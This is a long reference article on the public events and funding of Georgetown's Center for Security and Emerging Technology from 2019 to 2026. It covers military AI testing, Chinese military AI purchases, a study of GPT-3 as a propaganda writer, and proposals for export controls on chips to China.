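# Georgetown CSET's recorded events on AI policy and national security, 2019 to 2026

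## What CSET is and how its public events work

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Its researchers study how artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing and biotechnology affect national security, and write mainly for decision-makers in Congress and the federal agencies. Since 2019 CSET has also held public panels, webinars and conferences, and posted recordings of many of them.

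Jason Matheny founded the centre in January 2019 within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. He had directed IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. The launch announcement, Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown*, promised "nonpartisan analysis and advice". Several founding staff later appear as speakers: Dewey Murdick, a data scientist from the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA; William Hannas, who had followed Chinese science for the CIA; Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity; and Helen Toner, who came from the foundation that paid for the centre.

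Murdick was director by August 2021, after Matheny had left for the Biden White House. Toner took over as interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). Her title still included "interim" when she testified to the Senate on 22 April 2026, but by August 2026 it no longer did on her staff profile, CSET's *Helen Toner*.

The centre began with two people and had 63 full-time staff in 2023, according to its fifth-anniversary review (CSET, 2023); Toner spoke of a 50-person team when she took over. Research teams cover military uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, governance, the workforce, and China's technology programmes. A data team and a translation service support them. By the end of 2023, the translation service had translated 510 foreign documents, mostly Chinese, into English and published 192 of them.

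### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $55 million over five years to start the centre. It explained the decision at length in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Murdick described this first grant as "basically a risk". Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and another $38.92 million over three years that August, bringing the total to about $102 million. CSET expected the 2021 money to last through 2025.

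In its 2019 decision, the foundation wrote that Matheny's leadership was a large part of its case for supporting CSET, and that it would have to reconsider if he left. He left within about two years, but the foundation made its second-largest grant a few months later.

Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation committed $5 million over five years to the CyberAI Project, CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. The 2023 review also lists the Musk Foundation and the NobleReach Foundation as donors of between $1 million and $6 million each. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a rather different group of donors for 2025. Google.org and Craig Falls gave at least $1 million each. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave between $100,000 and $999,999, Apple gave less than $100,000, and Nvidia, whose AI chips the US government restricts, gave less than $15,000. Open Philanthropy,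 which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is not listed for that year, though CSET may still have been spending its earlier grants.

### Four subjects behind most of the events

Chips matter because training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, and only a few companies can design or make the best ones. CSET's researchers treat AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power. Of the three, computing power is the easiest for a government to control, because chips are physical goods made in a few factories.

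Export controls are rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can go to certain countries or buyers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the Biden administration applied export controls to advanced chips bound for China, and it issued a more complex version a year later. Export controls can also hurt the country that imposes them. In its letter on 2022, CSET gave the example of the satellite industry, where earlier American restrictions had damaged American firms.

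Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities to equip its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It complicates export decisions because a chip sold to a civilian buyer, or the results of a joint research project, may end up with the military. How much weight the policy deserves depends on how well it works, so CSET's researchers looked for evidence in Chinese procurement records.

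The last factor is skilled workers. Visa rules, university places and government hiring all affect who builds AI systems and where. CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that "the main resource is the human". It contrasted this finding with the popular view that progress depends only on more computing power.

### The kinds of event

Most often, CSET researchers present a new report, usually online and sometimes with an outside guest. In April 2023, Heather Frase discussed her work on evaluating AI systems that do very different jobs. Sometimes a CSET host interviews an official instead. Guests have included Michael Kratsios in 2020, when he was the Pentagon's acting research chief, and later Alan Estevez, when he was head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

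CSET also hosts presentations of work done outside the center. The consulting firm WestExec Advisors presented its report on how the Pentagon should test AI, and in 2024 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding talked about his book on technology and the rise of great powers. Larger events are rarer. CSET and Georgetown's Center for Security Studies jointly held the Kalaris Conference, an all-day meeting on intelligence, in 2019 and 2023. CSET also held a half-day conference on military AI in August 2024 and began an annual Spring Symposium in April 2025. The NobleReach Foundation sponsored the 2026 symposium, which was about the technology workforce.

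A recording or transcript of an official answering questions is more useful as evidence than one of a researcher presenting a report, because the official may say something that isn't available anywhere else. The researcher tends to go over material that the report covers better.

### One seminar from invitation to archive

The seminar of 5 December 2022 is unusually well documented. It introduced the Emerging Technology Observatory, a set of public data tools that CSET had just launched. Georgetown University advertised it in *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory*, and the technology-news site OODA Loop reprinted the invitation on the day of the seminar in *Introducing the CSET Emerging Technology Observatory*.

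The session was part of CSET's Security and Emerging Technology Seminar Series. According to the invitation, the series aimed to bring government and private-sector leaders together to discuss how AI, biotechnology and other new technologies "alter the national and international security landscape". People registered through Zoom for a 4 p.m. start. CSET offered live captions and asked for other accessibility requests by 1 December. It promised to post a recording on its website by 6 December and to email links to everyone who had registered.

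Zachary Arnold, who led the Observatory's analysis, demonstrated three tools:

- the Supply Chain Explorer, on how the world makes semiconductors
- the Country Activity Tracker, which compares countries on measures of AI activity
- the Map of Science, for exploring research worldwide

He then discussed the tools with Melissa Flagg, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for research, and John VerWey of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who had worked on trade at the Commerce Department and elsewhere. Both had long government experience, but they also had ties to CSET, Flagg as a senior advisor and VerWey as a consultant, so the panel had no real outsider to point out the tools' weaknesses.

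CSET's archived page *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory* has both a recording and a transcript. When OODA Loop pointed its readers to the recording in January 2023, it noted that CSET would share a transcript once it had one. Many of CSET's event pages have only a video and a short description, so readers who want the content in writing have to rely on a recap, press coverage or the report under discussion. CSET has since expanded the Observatory from three tools to eight.

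### How many events, and on what

CSET's online listing, *Events*, has 52 different entries from June 2019 to March 2026. The table below counts 49 of them. It leaves out Matheny's testimony to the House Budget Committee and two of the earliest entries, which are testimony to a congressional commission on China and a webinar that the Brookings Institution hosted.

| Year | Military and intelligence | China, chips and competition | AI rules, testing, government use and disinformation | Workforce | Other | Total |
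|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020–2022 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 21 |
| 2023 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2026 (to March) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 49 |

Each event counts once, under its main subject, and events about the PLA count under China. "Other" covers biotechnology, cyber defence, alliances, forecasting and data tools. The listing runs newest first, and some entries can be dated only by their position in it, so 2020 to 2022 share a row and three events that fell around a New Year count toward the earlier year. Someone else sorting the same entries would put a few of them in different columns.

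More events deal with China and competition than with any other subject. The clearest change in topics came in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and President Biden's executive order on AI, when five of the eleven events covered AI rules, government use of AI or disinformation.

The totals are a minimum. CSET (2024) claimed 20 events for 2024 in a year-end fundraising post, nearly twice the number in the table. Closed workshops and roundtables may explain some of the gap.

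### Who was listening

Good audience figures do not exist for most of these events. CSET's annual reports for 2023 and 2025 and its letter on 2022 give no video views. The 2025 report does give attendance for a few gatherings. More than 150 policy experts saw the governance team present an update of the Supply Chain Explorer, and the data team hosted more than 30 experts at a workshop on open science.

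CSET discloses more about its direct dealings with officials. For 2023 it reported more than 300 briefings, more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" and eight testimonies. It does not define an engagement, so the 600 is hard to interpret. For 2024 it reported 200 briefings to people in government and industry, or ten for every event it held. If these numbers are roughly right, public events are a small part of how CSET reaches policymakers, and a webinar's low viewership is weak evidence that nobody in government absorbed the research behind it.

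### The argument over Open Philanthropy's influence

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the article for Fortune, writing that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that it had ties to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The worry was that one donor's views on AI were getting undue weight. In Lazzaro's summary, this criticism is about the fellows, and applying it to CSET would require further argument.

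The conservative Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) describes CSET as funded "almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. It mainly reports that Matheny, by then in the White House, brought in Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China. Moskovitz had meanwhile invested in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that such borrowed staff were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

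Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The federal government also reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary each month, which weakens the financial link. The Examiner concedes that ties to CSET do not show that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often back people who already agree with them. CSET's culture statement describes its approach in general terms as "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives".

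What Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 is the most useful evidence, and it supports both sides. The foundation chose Matheny partly because he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and broadly shared its approach to doing good. It also listed preparing staff for key roles in the policy community among CSET's goals. Movement from CSET into government was therefore planned from the start, and a critic can reasonably call it influence. Buchanan was far from the only example. In 2022, four CSET researchers began one-year fellowships at agencies such as State, Defense and Commerce.

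But the same document makes it hard to say what the influence was meant to achieve. Open Philanthropy feared that heavy regulation of AI might come too early and do harm. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents. Yet 14 of CSET's 49 public events were on China, chips and competition, the largest group in the table. If the foundation was trying to set the agenda for these events, it was not very effective. The stronger version of the criticism concerns which people a donor chooses to equip with a centre and a route into government, and a count of events cannot test that.

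## 2019 to 2021: Pentagon AI, China's technology and machine-written disinformation

CSET's first large public event was the Kalaris Intelligence Conference, held at Georgetown on 25 September 2019, eight months after the centre opened. Georgetown's Center for Security Studies had previously run the annual conference with a federal intelligence agency. That year the organisers took AI as the theme and chose CSET as the partner instead, as The Georgetown Voice reported in *Georgetown Research Centers Host AI Conference* (2019).

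Sue Gordon gave the opening keynote. She had resigned the month before as principal deputy director of national intelligence, the second-highest post in US intelligence. She thought the agencies had lost much of the advantage that technology once gave them, because anyone could now get the same tools and data. She expected the government to keep trailing private companies in most areas of AI. According to Nextgov's *Spy Agencies Must Work Through AI’s Ethical Issues, Former Leader Says* (2019), she wanted agencies to become "fast followers" that buy commercial tools soon after they reach the market.

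Gordon also wanted intelligence agencies to use far more outside information. Breaking Defense's *IC must embrace public data to use AI effectively* (2019) has the most detail on this part of her speech. She said that the people who collect intelligence should stop deciding how others may use it, and she suggested a separate centre for unclassified sources, which the agencies find hard to handle. Gordon and her fellow speaker Ellen McCarthy, the State Department's intelligence chief, also warned that AI can alter data in ways that mislead analysts, so agencies that take in more outside data would have more to check.

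CSET's own summary, *2019 Kalaris Conference* (2019), has a different main message, that American security would suffer unless the United States worked with allies to invest wisely in AI. The press and student accounts give allies little space. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Real Minds Gather to Discuss Artificial Intelligence at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference* (2019), the panel on international competition talked mostly about talent and basic research. Two panellists warned against simply copying other countries' policies, since higher spending does not always bring superiority.

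The other keynote speaker was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The Pentagon had set it up in 2018 to get AI into use quickly. Its early projects were modest, such as predicting when equipment would need repair and assessing flood damage. Shanahan told Matheny, who interviewed him on stage, that finding, cleaning and labelling data made up 80 percent of the challenge. He also said he was "putting a lot of weight" on Matheny's shoulders, because he thought CSET could produce recommendations for the whole of society. A friendly remark to a host is weak evidence of influence, but it does show that the head of the Pentagon's AI office was paying attention to a centre less than a year old.

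The sharpest disagreement came in the last panel, on whether AI companies should work with the government. In 2018 Google had decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in imagery, after thousands of employees protested. Raj Shah, who used to lead the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, attributed such reluctance to misunderstandings and to Pentagon software contracts that were too small to interest the companies. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and a CSET research fellow, thought such a powerful technology deserved the scrutiny. He suggested that companies might be more willing to work with the government if it disclosed more about how it planned to use AI.

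### Kratsios's first appearance as Pentagon research chief

On 13 August 2020 CSET posted a conversation between Matheny and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer. A month earlier Kratsios had also become acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, which put him in charge of a $60 billion research budget. The conversation was his first public appearance in the new role. He and Matheny recorded it in advance, so the audience could not ask questions.

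According to CSET's recap, Kratsios had three priorities. He wanted to use the Pentagon's special legal powers and test sites to try out new technology, to rethink the government's role in research and its dealings with private companies, and to work with allies so that research came from more places and their equipment worked together. MeriTalk reported that his example of the first was testing 5G mobile networks with industry at several military bases. The third is a more specific version of the case for allies that CSET had drawn from the Kalaris conference.

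He also said that separate Pentagon laboratories sometimes do similar research without knowing it, and that technologies that must work together in one weapon are developed in isolation. Kratsios wanted his office to settle disagreements between the laboratories, according to Defense News' *New Pentagon tech chief to focus on improving project coordination* (2020). The trade publication Inside Defense wrote, in an article that CSET reposted, that Kratsios talked about start-ups and commercial technology, while his predecessor, the physicist Mike Griffin, had usually spoken in public about missile defence and hypersonic missiles.

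A few months later, the think tank CNAS (2020) cited this event for Kratsios's list of priority technologies (microelectronics, 5G, hypersonics and AI) and showed that senior Pentagon figures disagreed about what came first. Mark Esper, the defense secretary, had named AI as his top priority, but a budget review under his leadership put nuclear modernisation first.

### Testing military AI

On 6 October 2020 CSET hosted a panel on test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the process by which the Pentagon checks that a system works and is safe to field. WestExec Advisors had released its report on the subject, *Building Trust Through Testing*, the day before. Its three authors all spoke:

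- Michèle Flournoy, WestExec's managing partner, who had been the Pentagon's policy chief under President Obama
- Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser and deputy director of the CIA
- Gabrielle Chefitz, a senior associate at WestExec

Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing, and Ashley Llorens, who directed AI and robotics research at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, joined them. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, moderated.

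Open Philanthropy was the main funder of both the report and CSET, which hosted the event. In February 2020 the foundation awarded WestExec a contract, eventually worth $540,000, to produce and distribute the report, as it disclosed in *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* (2020). Neither CSET's event page nor its recap mentions this. The report's subject fits the foundation's worry about accidents, so this event is a better example of CSET presenting its funder's concerns than the events on China are.

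#### Why the usual tests fit badly

A team testing a conventional weapon can rely on physics and a documented design. If a missile flies well at several speeds and altitudes, the team can infer with some confidence how it will fly in between. Older AI programs, with rules written by people, pose no special testing problem either. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats them as "just software".

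In machine learning, developers show a model many examples and correct its errors instead of writing rules for it to follow. The model's internal numbers, or parameters, adjust until its answers improve. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no meaning that a tester could identify. If a model has learned to find tanks in photographs taken in summer, a high score on more summer photographs is poor evidence of how well it will find them in snow, and the tester has no design document that explains how snow would affect it.

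Testers also cannot try every possible input. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. Sampling a few thousand of them is not enough, because a small change in the input can flip a model's output. Developers also keep retraining models on new data, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many AI components.

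The panel also discussed difficulties with military use, according to CSET's recap. Flournoy said "the adversary gets a vote," meaning that an enemy can plant bad data or try to make the system malfunction. She said the Pentagon should therefore pay for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Llorens said that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a test range, because engineers first have to work out which failsafes to build in. Pinelis wanted testers to study the operators too, since people may behave differently when a machine is helping them.

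#### What WestExec recommended

The report made three main recommendations. The Pentagon should fund research on testing with industry and universities, create a body in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to coordinate testing across the services, and write a framework for machine learning that demands more evidence where a failure would do more harm. According to FedScoop's article on the event, which CSET reposted as *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, the coordinating body would be a team with members from across the department that would report to the deputy secretary. The authors also asked Congress to give the Pentagon more flexible authority to buy testing tools. Chefitz suggested learning from private companies, including from accidents with self-driving cars.

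Haines said the military would have to meet high standards, and that the question was whether it could do so in a way that "promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it". Pinelis reported a fear inside the Pentagon that testing could become a "bottleneck". According to the report, testing instead speeds up deployment, because commanders will not use systems they distrust. This is plausible, but it assumes that distrust is what holds systems back. If leaders are willing to field AI without much testing, more testing only delays them. Nobody on the panel was there to argue that side. Three of the speakers had written the report, and the other two had jobs helping to develop or test such systems.

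#### What became of the recommendations

A special framework was the idea the Pentagon most clearly adopted, though it took more than four years. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Pentagon tells test teams to join a project while developers are still building the model, and to supplement physical trials with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system stays within set limits. The first edition mostly left generative AI, which writes text and makes images, for later editions.

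Coordination improved in part. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which reported to the deputy secretary and published its own testing frameworks. The office's job is much wider than that of the team WestExec proposed. Outside reviewers still saw much to do in research and practice. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter of a 2023 National Academies study for the Air Force, described remaining policy gaps. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, called for a shift to continuous testing.

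It is hard to say how much of this WestExec caused. JAIC officials were already working on several of the same problems and gave interviews for the report, so some of the report's advice to JAIC probably started as their own ideas.

Since 2025 the Pentagon has instead reduced independent oversight. That May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the office that oversees operational testing, which tries out weapons under realistic conditions before they reach troops. The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The number of weapons programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some of those dropped had finished testing or ended. The cuts also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies, according to Defense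 News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one. Hegseth openly accepted this tradeoff: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that an operation then under way was proving the power of AI in real conflict. "The question now is not whether it works," he said, but how to extend it to three million users. Flournoy's panel would have wanted to know before the war whether it worked.

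### The AI commission and the speakers' later offices

In 2021 CSET held several events with NSCAI, Matheny's AI commission. The commission's final report, released that March, warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and CSET hosted a discussion of its findings. On 9 June, 23 June and 7 July, CSET held online sessions with the commission and CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the Navy. CNA's *AI Event Series* (2021) lists their subjects as AI and national security, the requirements for using AI, and "responsible AI". These events helped publicise a report that CSET's founding director had helped shape, so they are not an outside check on it.

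By then two people from the events of 2020 had moved into government. Haines became director of national intelligence in January 2021, less than four months after the testing panel, and served until January 2025. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 as a senior official for technology and national security, and left in 2022 to lead the RAND Corporation. Kratsios left government when the first Trump administration ended. He returned under the second, and the Senate confirmed him as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025. Flournoy, whom FedScoop had described as a possible defense secretary, did not get the post.

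This is an impressive list for a centre in its second year. It shows whom CSET could bring together, but not that any event changed policy. CSET invited Haines and Kratsios largely because they had already held senior posts, and neither needed a webinar to be appointed to another.

### Counting the Chinese military's AI purchases

Several of CSET's 2021 events covered how China acquires foreign know-how and how its government funds AI. In the one most directly relevant to the Pentagon, Shanahan, by then retired, returned to discuss Chinese military AI with the CSET analyst Ryan Fedasiuk. CSET's listing describes their conversation in one line. The study behind the event, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, sets out the evidence but not Shanahan's view of it.

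Much earlier writing on the subject relied on Chinese speeches and strategy papers, which describe what officers hope to have. Fedasiuk and his co-authors looked at what China's armed forces, the PLA, were buying. They found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, or about one record in 200. That share is a poor measure of AI's importance, since a contract for spare parts counts as much as one for a drone.

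The purchases covered intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. Some resembled what the JAIC had been buying. Others were clearly relevant to a war with the United States, such as systems to track US Navy ships or simulate operations around Taiwan. The study estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

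The finding most clearly useful for policy was that most of the 273 suppliers were private companies, many of them young, and only 8 percent appeared on US export-control or sanctions lists. This is some of the best early evidence that military-civil fusion was working, at least for procurement. It also suggests that a list of known military companies will miss most of the important suppliers.

Public records leave out secret purchases, which probably include some of the most advanced systems, and military laboratories' in-house work. A contract shows that someone agreed to pay for a product, but not whether the product worked or reached a combat unit. One year of records also cannot reveal a trend. CSET returned to this kind of evidence in 2025, using newer contracts.

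### GPT-3 as a writer of propaganda

In September 2021 Andrew Lohn, Katerina Sedova and Micah Musser gave a CSET webinar on whether language models could produce disinformation. They discussed GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before and which continues any text a user gives it. According to CSET's listing, the speakers raised alarms. They had given their reasons in *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study they published in May with Ben Buchanan.

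The researchers gave GPT-3 six jobs that a propagandist might want done:

- write many short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change
- develop a short prompt into a longer article
- rewrite a news story with a new slant
- invent conspiracy theories in the style of QAnon
- write messages that set social groups against each other
- change readers' minds on a political question

GPT-3 wrote short messages with little human help. It imitated QAnon easily, though the researchers could not tell how believers would react. It wrote longer articles more consistently after extra training on suitable examples. For divisive messages and persuasion, the best results came when a person worked with the model and chose its most usable output.

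To measure persuasion, the team surveyed people on two foreign policy questions, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. Among people who saw no messages about sanctions, 51 percent supported them and 22 percent opposed them. Among those who read five short messages against sanctions, written by GPT-3 and picked by the researchers, 33 percent supported them and 40 percent opposed them.

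That is a large shift for five short messages, and probably larger than a real campaign would achieve. The survey showed respondents the messages directly, whereas a user scrolling through a feed might skip them or see replies that disagree. It recorded opinions soon after reading, so it cannot show whether the change lasted. People had also picked the messages, so the result reflects what a human editor can do with a fast writing tool. The study judged that spreading the text would still take fake accounts and other infrastructure, and recommended that defenders concentrate on finding those, since machine-written text is hard to identify.

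Later experiments have used conversation instead of the five fixed messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

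## 2022 to 2023: Computer chips, export controls and investment in China

After counting the Chinese military's AI purchases, CSET held events in 2022 and 2023 on what the US government could do about China's access to technology. It could control exports with allies, stop American investors from funding Chinese AI companies, and pay for chip factories in the United States. The Biden administration acted on all three ideas between August 2022 and August 2023, sometimes within months of a CSET event, but officials or members of Congress had taken up most of them first.

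### The proposal for a new export-control regime

On 23 May 2022, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein gave a webinar called "A New Export Control Regime for the 21st Century". Wolf, a trade lawyer and CSET senior fellow, had overseen export policy at the Commerce Department under President Obama. Weinstein studied technology competition with China at CSET. CSET's event page has a recording but only a short written summary. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) set out the full argument that month in the trade journal WorldECR.

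They started from the four international regimes, groups whose members agree on lists of goods to control. Three cover missiles, nuclear materials, and chemical and biological weapons. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. All four exist to stop dangerous weapons from spreading, and under its founding document Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members therefore cannot use it against China's military-civil fusion, or against governments that use ordinary commercial technology to watch and repress their citizens.

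The regimes also decide by consensus. Russia belongs to three of them, so it can block both new controls and its own expulsion. Russia chaired the missile regime in 2022, while its army was invading Ukraine. Only the Australia Group, which handles chemical and biological weapons, has neither Russia nor China as a member. Wolf later noted in his *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) that the Australia Group was also the only regime to have made material changes to its controls in recent years. This is decent evidence that the Russian veto matters.

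The United States can act alone, but a foreign company may then make the sale. Wolf argued that, over time, unilateral controls give American companies and their competitors a reason to develop the technology abroad, without American parts. Most allies could not easily join, because their laws let them control little beyond what was on the regimes' lists.

Russia's invasion changed this. Allied governments amended their laws so that they could block exports of unlisted goods to Russia, and their officials began working together daily. Wolf and Weinstein feared that the effort would fade unless these countries made it permanent. They proposed a fifth regime of "techno-democracies", democratic countries that produce advanced technology.

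Members would first put in writing the controls they had already imposed on Russia. They would then agree on a charter and quickly adopt one new measure to prove that the arrangement worked. Wolf and Weinstein suggested aligning the rules on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. In return, members would face fewer restrictions on trade with each other, and most US rules that apply to foreign-made goods would no longer cover their exports. Each country would need new legal powers and more technical staff.

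#### Objections

The main objection to the proposal is commercial. Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington’s Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, compared it with CoCom, the group that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Even then, allies wanted to trade, and Washington had to accept a shorter list of banned goods. China is much more important to the world economy than the Soviet Union was, and many allies see it as less of a direct threat. Chip companies also fund research from sales, so losing Chinese customers could slow the firms that the controls are meant to keep ahead. Germany was among the European countries that doubted whether closer alignment with Washington was worth the cost, according to CEPA's *Export Controls*.

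Wolf and Weinstein conceded part of this, writing that few issues are as clear as one country's invasion of another and that China would be a much harder case. Two years later Wolf told the commission that allies were still sceptical and that none would ever join a control whose only purpose was to help American industry.

Getting allies to join might not be enough either. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno studied CoCom's record in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) and found that such regimes tend to expand, which weakens enforcement and encourages partners to defect. CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and Lind and Mastanduno judged the controls on China to be similarly porous. Mark Dallas, a political scientist who supported a new regime, thought the need for agreement would limit controls to the most critical technologies. That limit would help curb expansion, though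 Dallas listed it among the "unexpected benefits" for China.

Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, preferred separate agreements among small groups of allies, each covering one area of technology. She argued for them at a Commerce Department advisory meeting, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can’t ‘Adapt’ to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022). Such agreements would be easier to negotiate than a regime that also covers human rights and supply chains, which is perhaps why later practice looks more like her proposal.

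#### From webinar to policy

According to CSET (2022), the trade publication Export Compliance Daily covered the webinar, and Forbes mentioned it in an article on the slow pace of action against China. In June, Dallas cited the plan in testimony to the US-China commission, Export Compliance Daily reported in *New Export Control Regime Could Reduce Trade Tensions, Counter China, Professor Says* (2022).

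Two days after the webinar, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said at the Atlantic Council think tank that a new export control regime was his "top priority" in the long term, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce 'Dedicated' to Building New Export Control Regime, Head of BIS Says* (2022). The webinar gave a detailed form to an idea that was already circulating. Commerce officials seem to have backed it in public about a week earlier, and in 2018 the State Department had brought together 15 countries to discuss keeping sensitive technology from China. CSET's Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn had also urged joint controls on chipmaking equipment before a Commerce committee in July 2020. Khan said that acting without full support from partners would be "worse than doing nothing at all", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through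 Stricter Export Controls* (2020).

Fortnam (2022) reported in *New export control regime requirements* that by July 2022 the United States had begun approaching allies about a fifth regime. In October it announced sweeping chip controls on its own, then pressed Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, to add theirs. On 7 December 2023 BIS issued three rules to coordinate controls and make trade with allies easier, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2023). Easier trade resembles one of the benefits Wolf and Weinstein had wanted to offer members, but in May 2024 Wolf was still asking Congress to support creating a regime.

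By 2026 some in Congress wanted to rely less on persuading allies. The proposed Match Act would extend US rules directly to foreign chipmaking equipment. Estevez, who had left office by then, opposed it because it would take away room to negotiate with allies.

### Estevez at CSET, December 2023

The October 2022 rules restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They also limited the work that American citizens and permanent residents could do for China's chip industry. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made versions for China that fell just below the limits. The US government tightened the rules in October 2023, and Nvidia began designing new chips for China.

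Buchanan, a former CSET researcher, helped design the 2022 rules. A few months before the rules, CSET's *Silicon Twist* identified 97 American-designed AI chips in Chinese military purchase records. The military bought them through intermediaries, including shell companies, and the researchers recommended new kinds of export control. The study's subject and timing make influence on the rules more plausible than in the case of the fifth regime, but they do not show that the study changed what officials wrote.

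On 7 December 2023 Estevez discussed his bureau's work at CSET. Wolf gave a short history of export controls, and the CSET analyst Hanna Dohmen asked the questions, according to CSET's *Discussion with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez*. The Export Practitioner (2023), a trade magazine, printed edited excerpts.

Estevez said that China was free to modernise its military, but "they just can't do it with our stuff". He said the controls were meant to impede China by making it spend more money and time to reach the same result. "Stop is pretty much an impossibility," he said. This is a modest goal for such sweeping rules. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had spoken of keeping adversaries "as far back as possible" in certain technologies.

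Estevez compared the controls on Russia to an anaconda slowly squeezing the life out of the defence industry, though probably too slowly for the Ukrainians. He said the United States was "sort of out of bullets" short of a full embargo, which could cut off medicines. Much of the work had moved to neighbouring countries, where companies founded after the invasion were importing electronics. Laptop shipments to Armenia had risen by 12,000 percent, he said, and population growth did not explain the increase. He told such governments that the United States would deal with the problem if they did not.

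He also expected Russia to reject American proposals on quantum technology at Wassenaar and the other members to go ahead anyway, by what he called "consensus -1". This would get around the Russian veto without a new regime. The veto was half of Wolf and Weinstein's case for creating one.

Estevez said that before controlling a biotechnology tool, BIS had to know whether it was a real choke point or something China could buy anywhere. The same machine might help develop both a weapon and a cancer treatment, and he did not want to stop China from curing cancer.

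Estevez wanted more money, better software and more technical experts. His model was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where scientists come from universities and companies for a few years to work on hard problems. BIS lacked DARPA's special hiring powers, and the job it offered scientists, explaining how to regulate their field, was less exciting.

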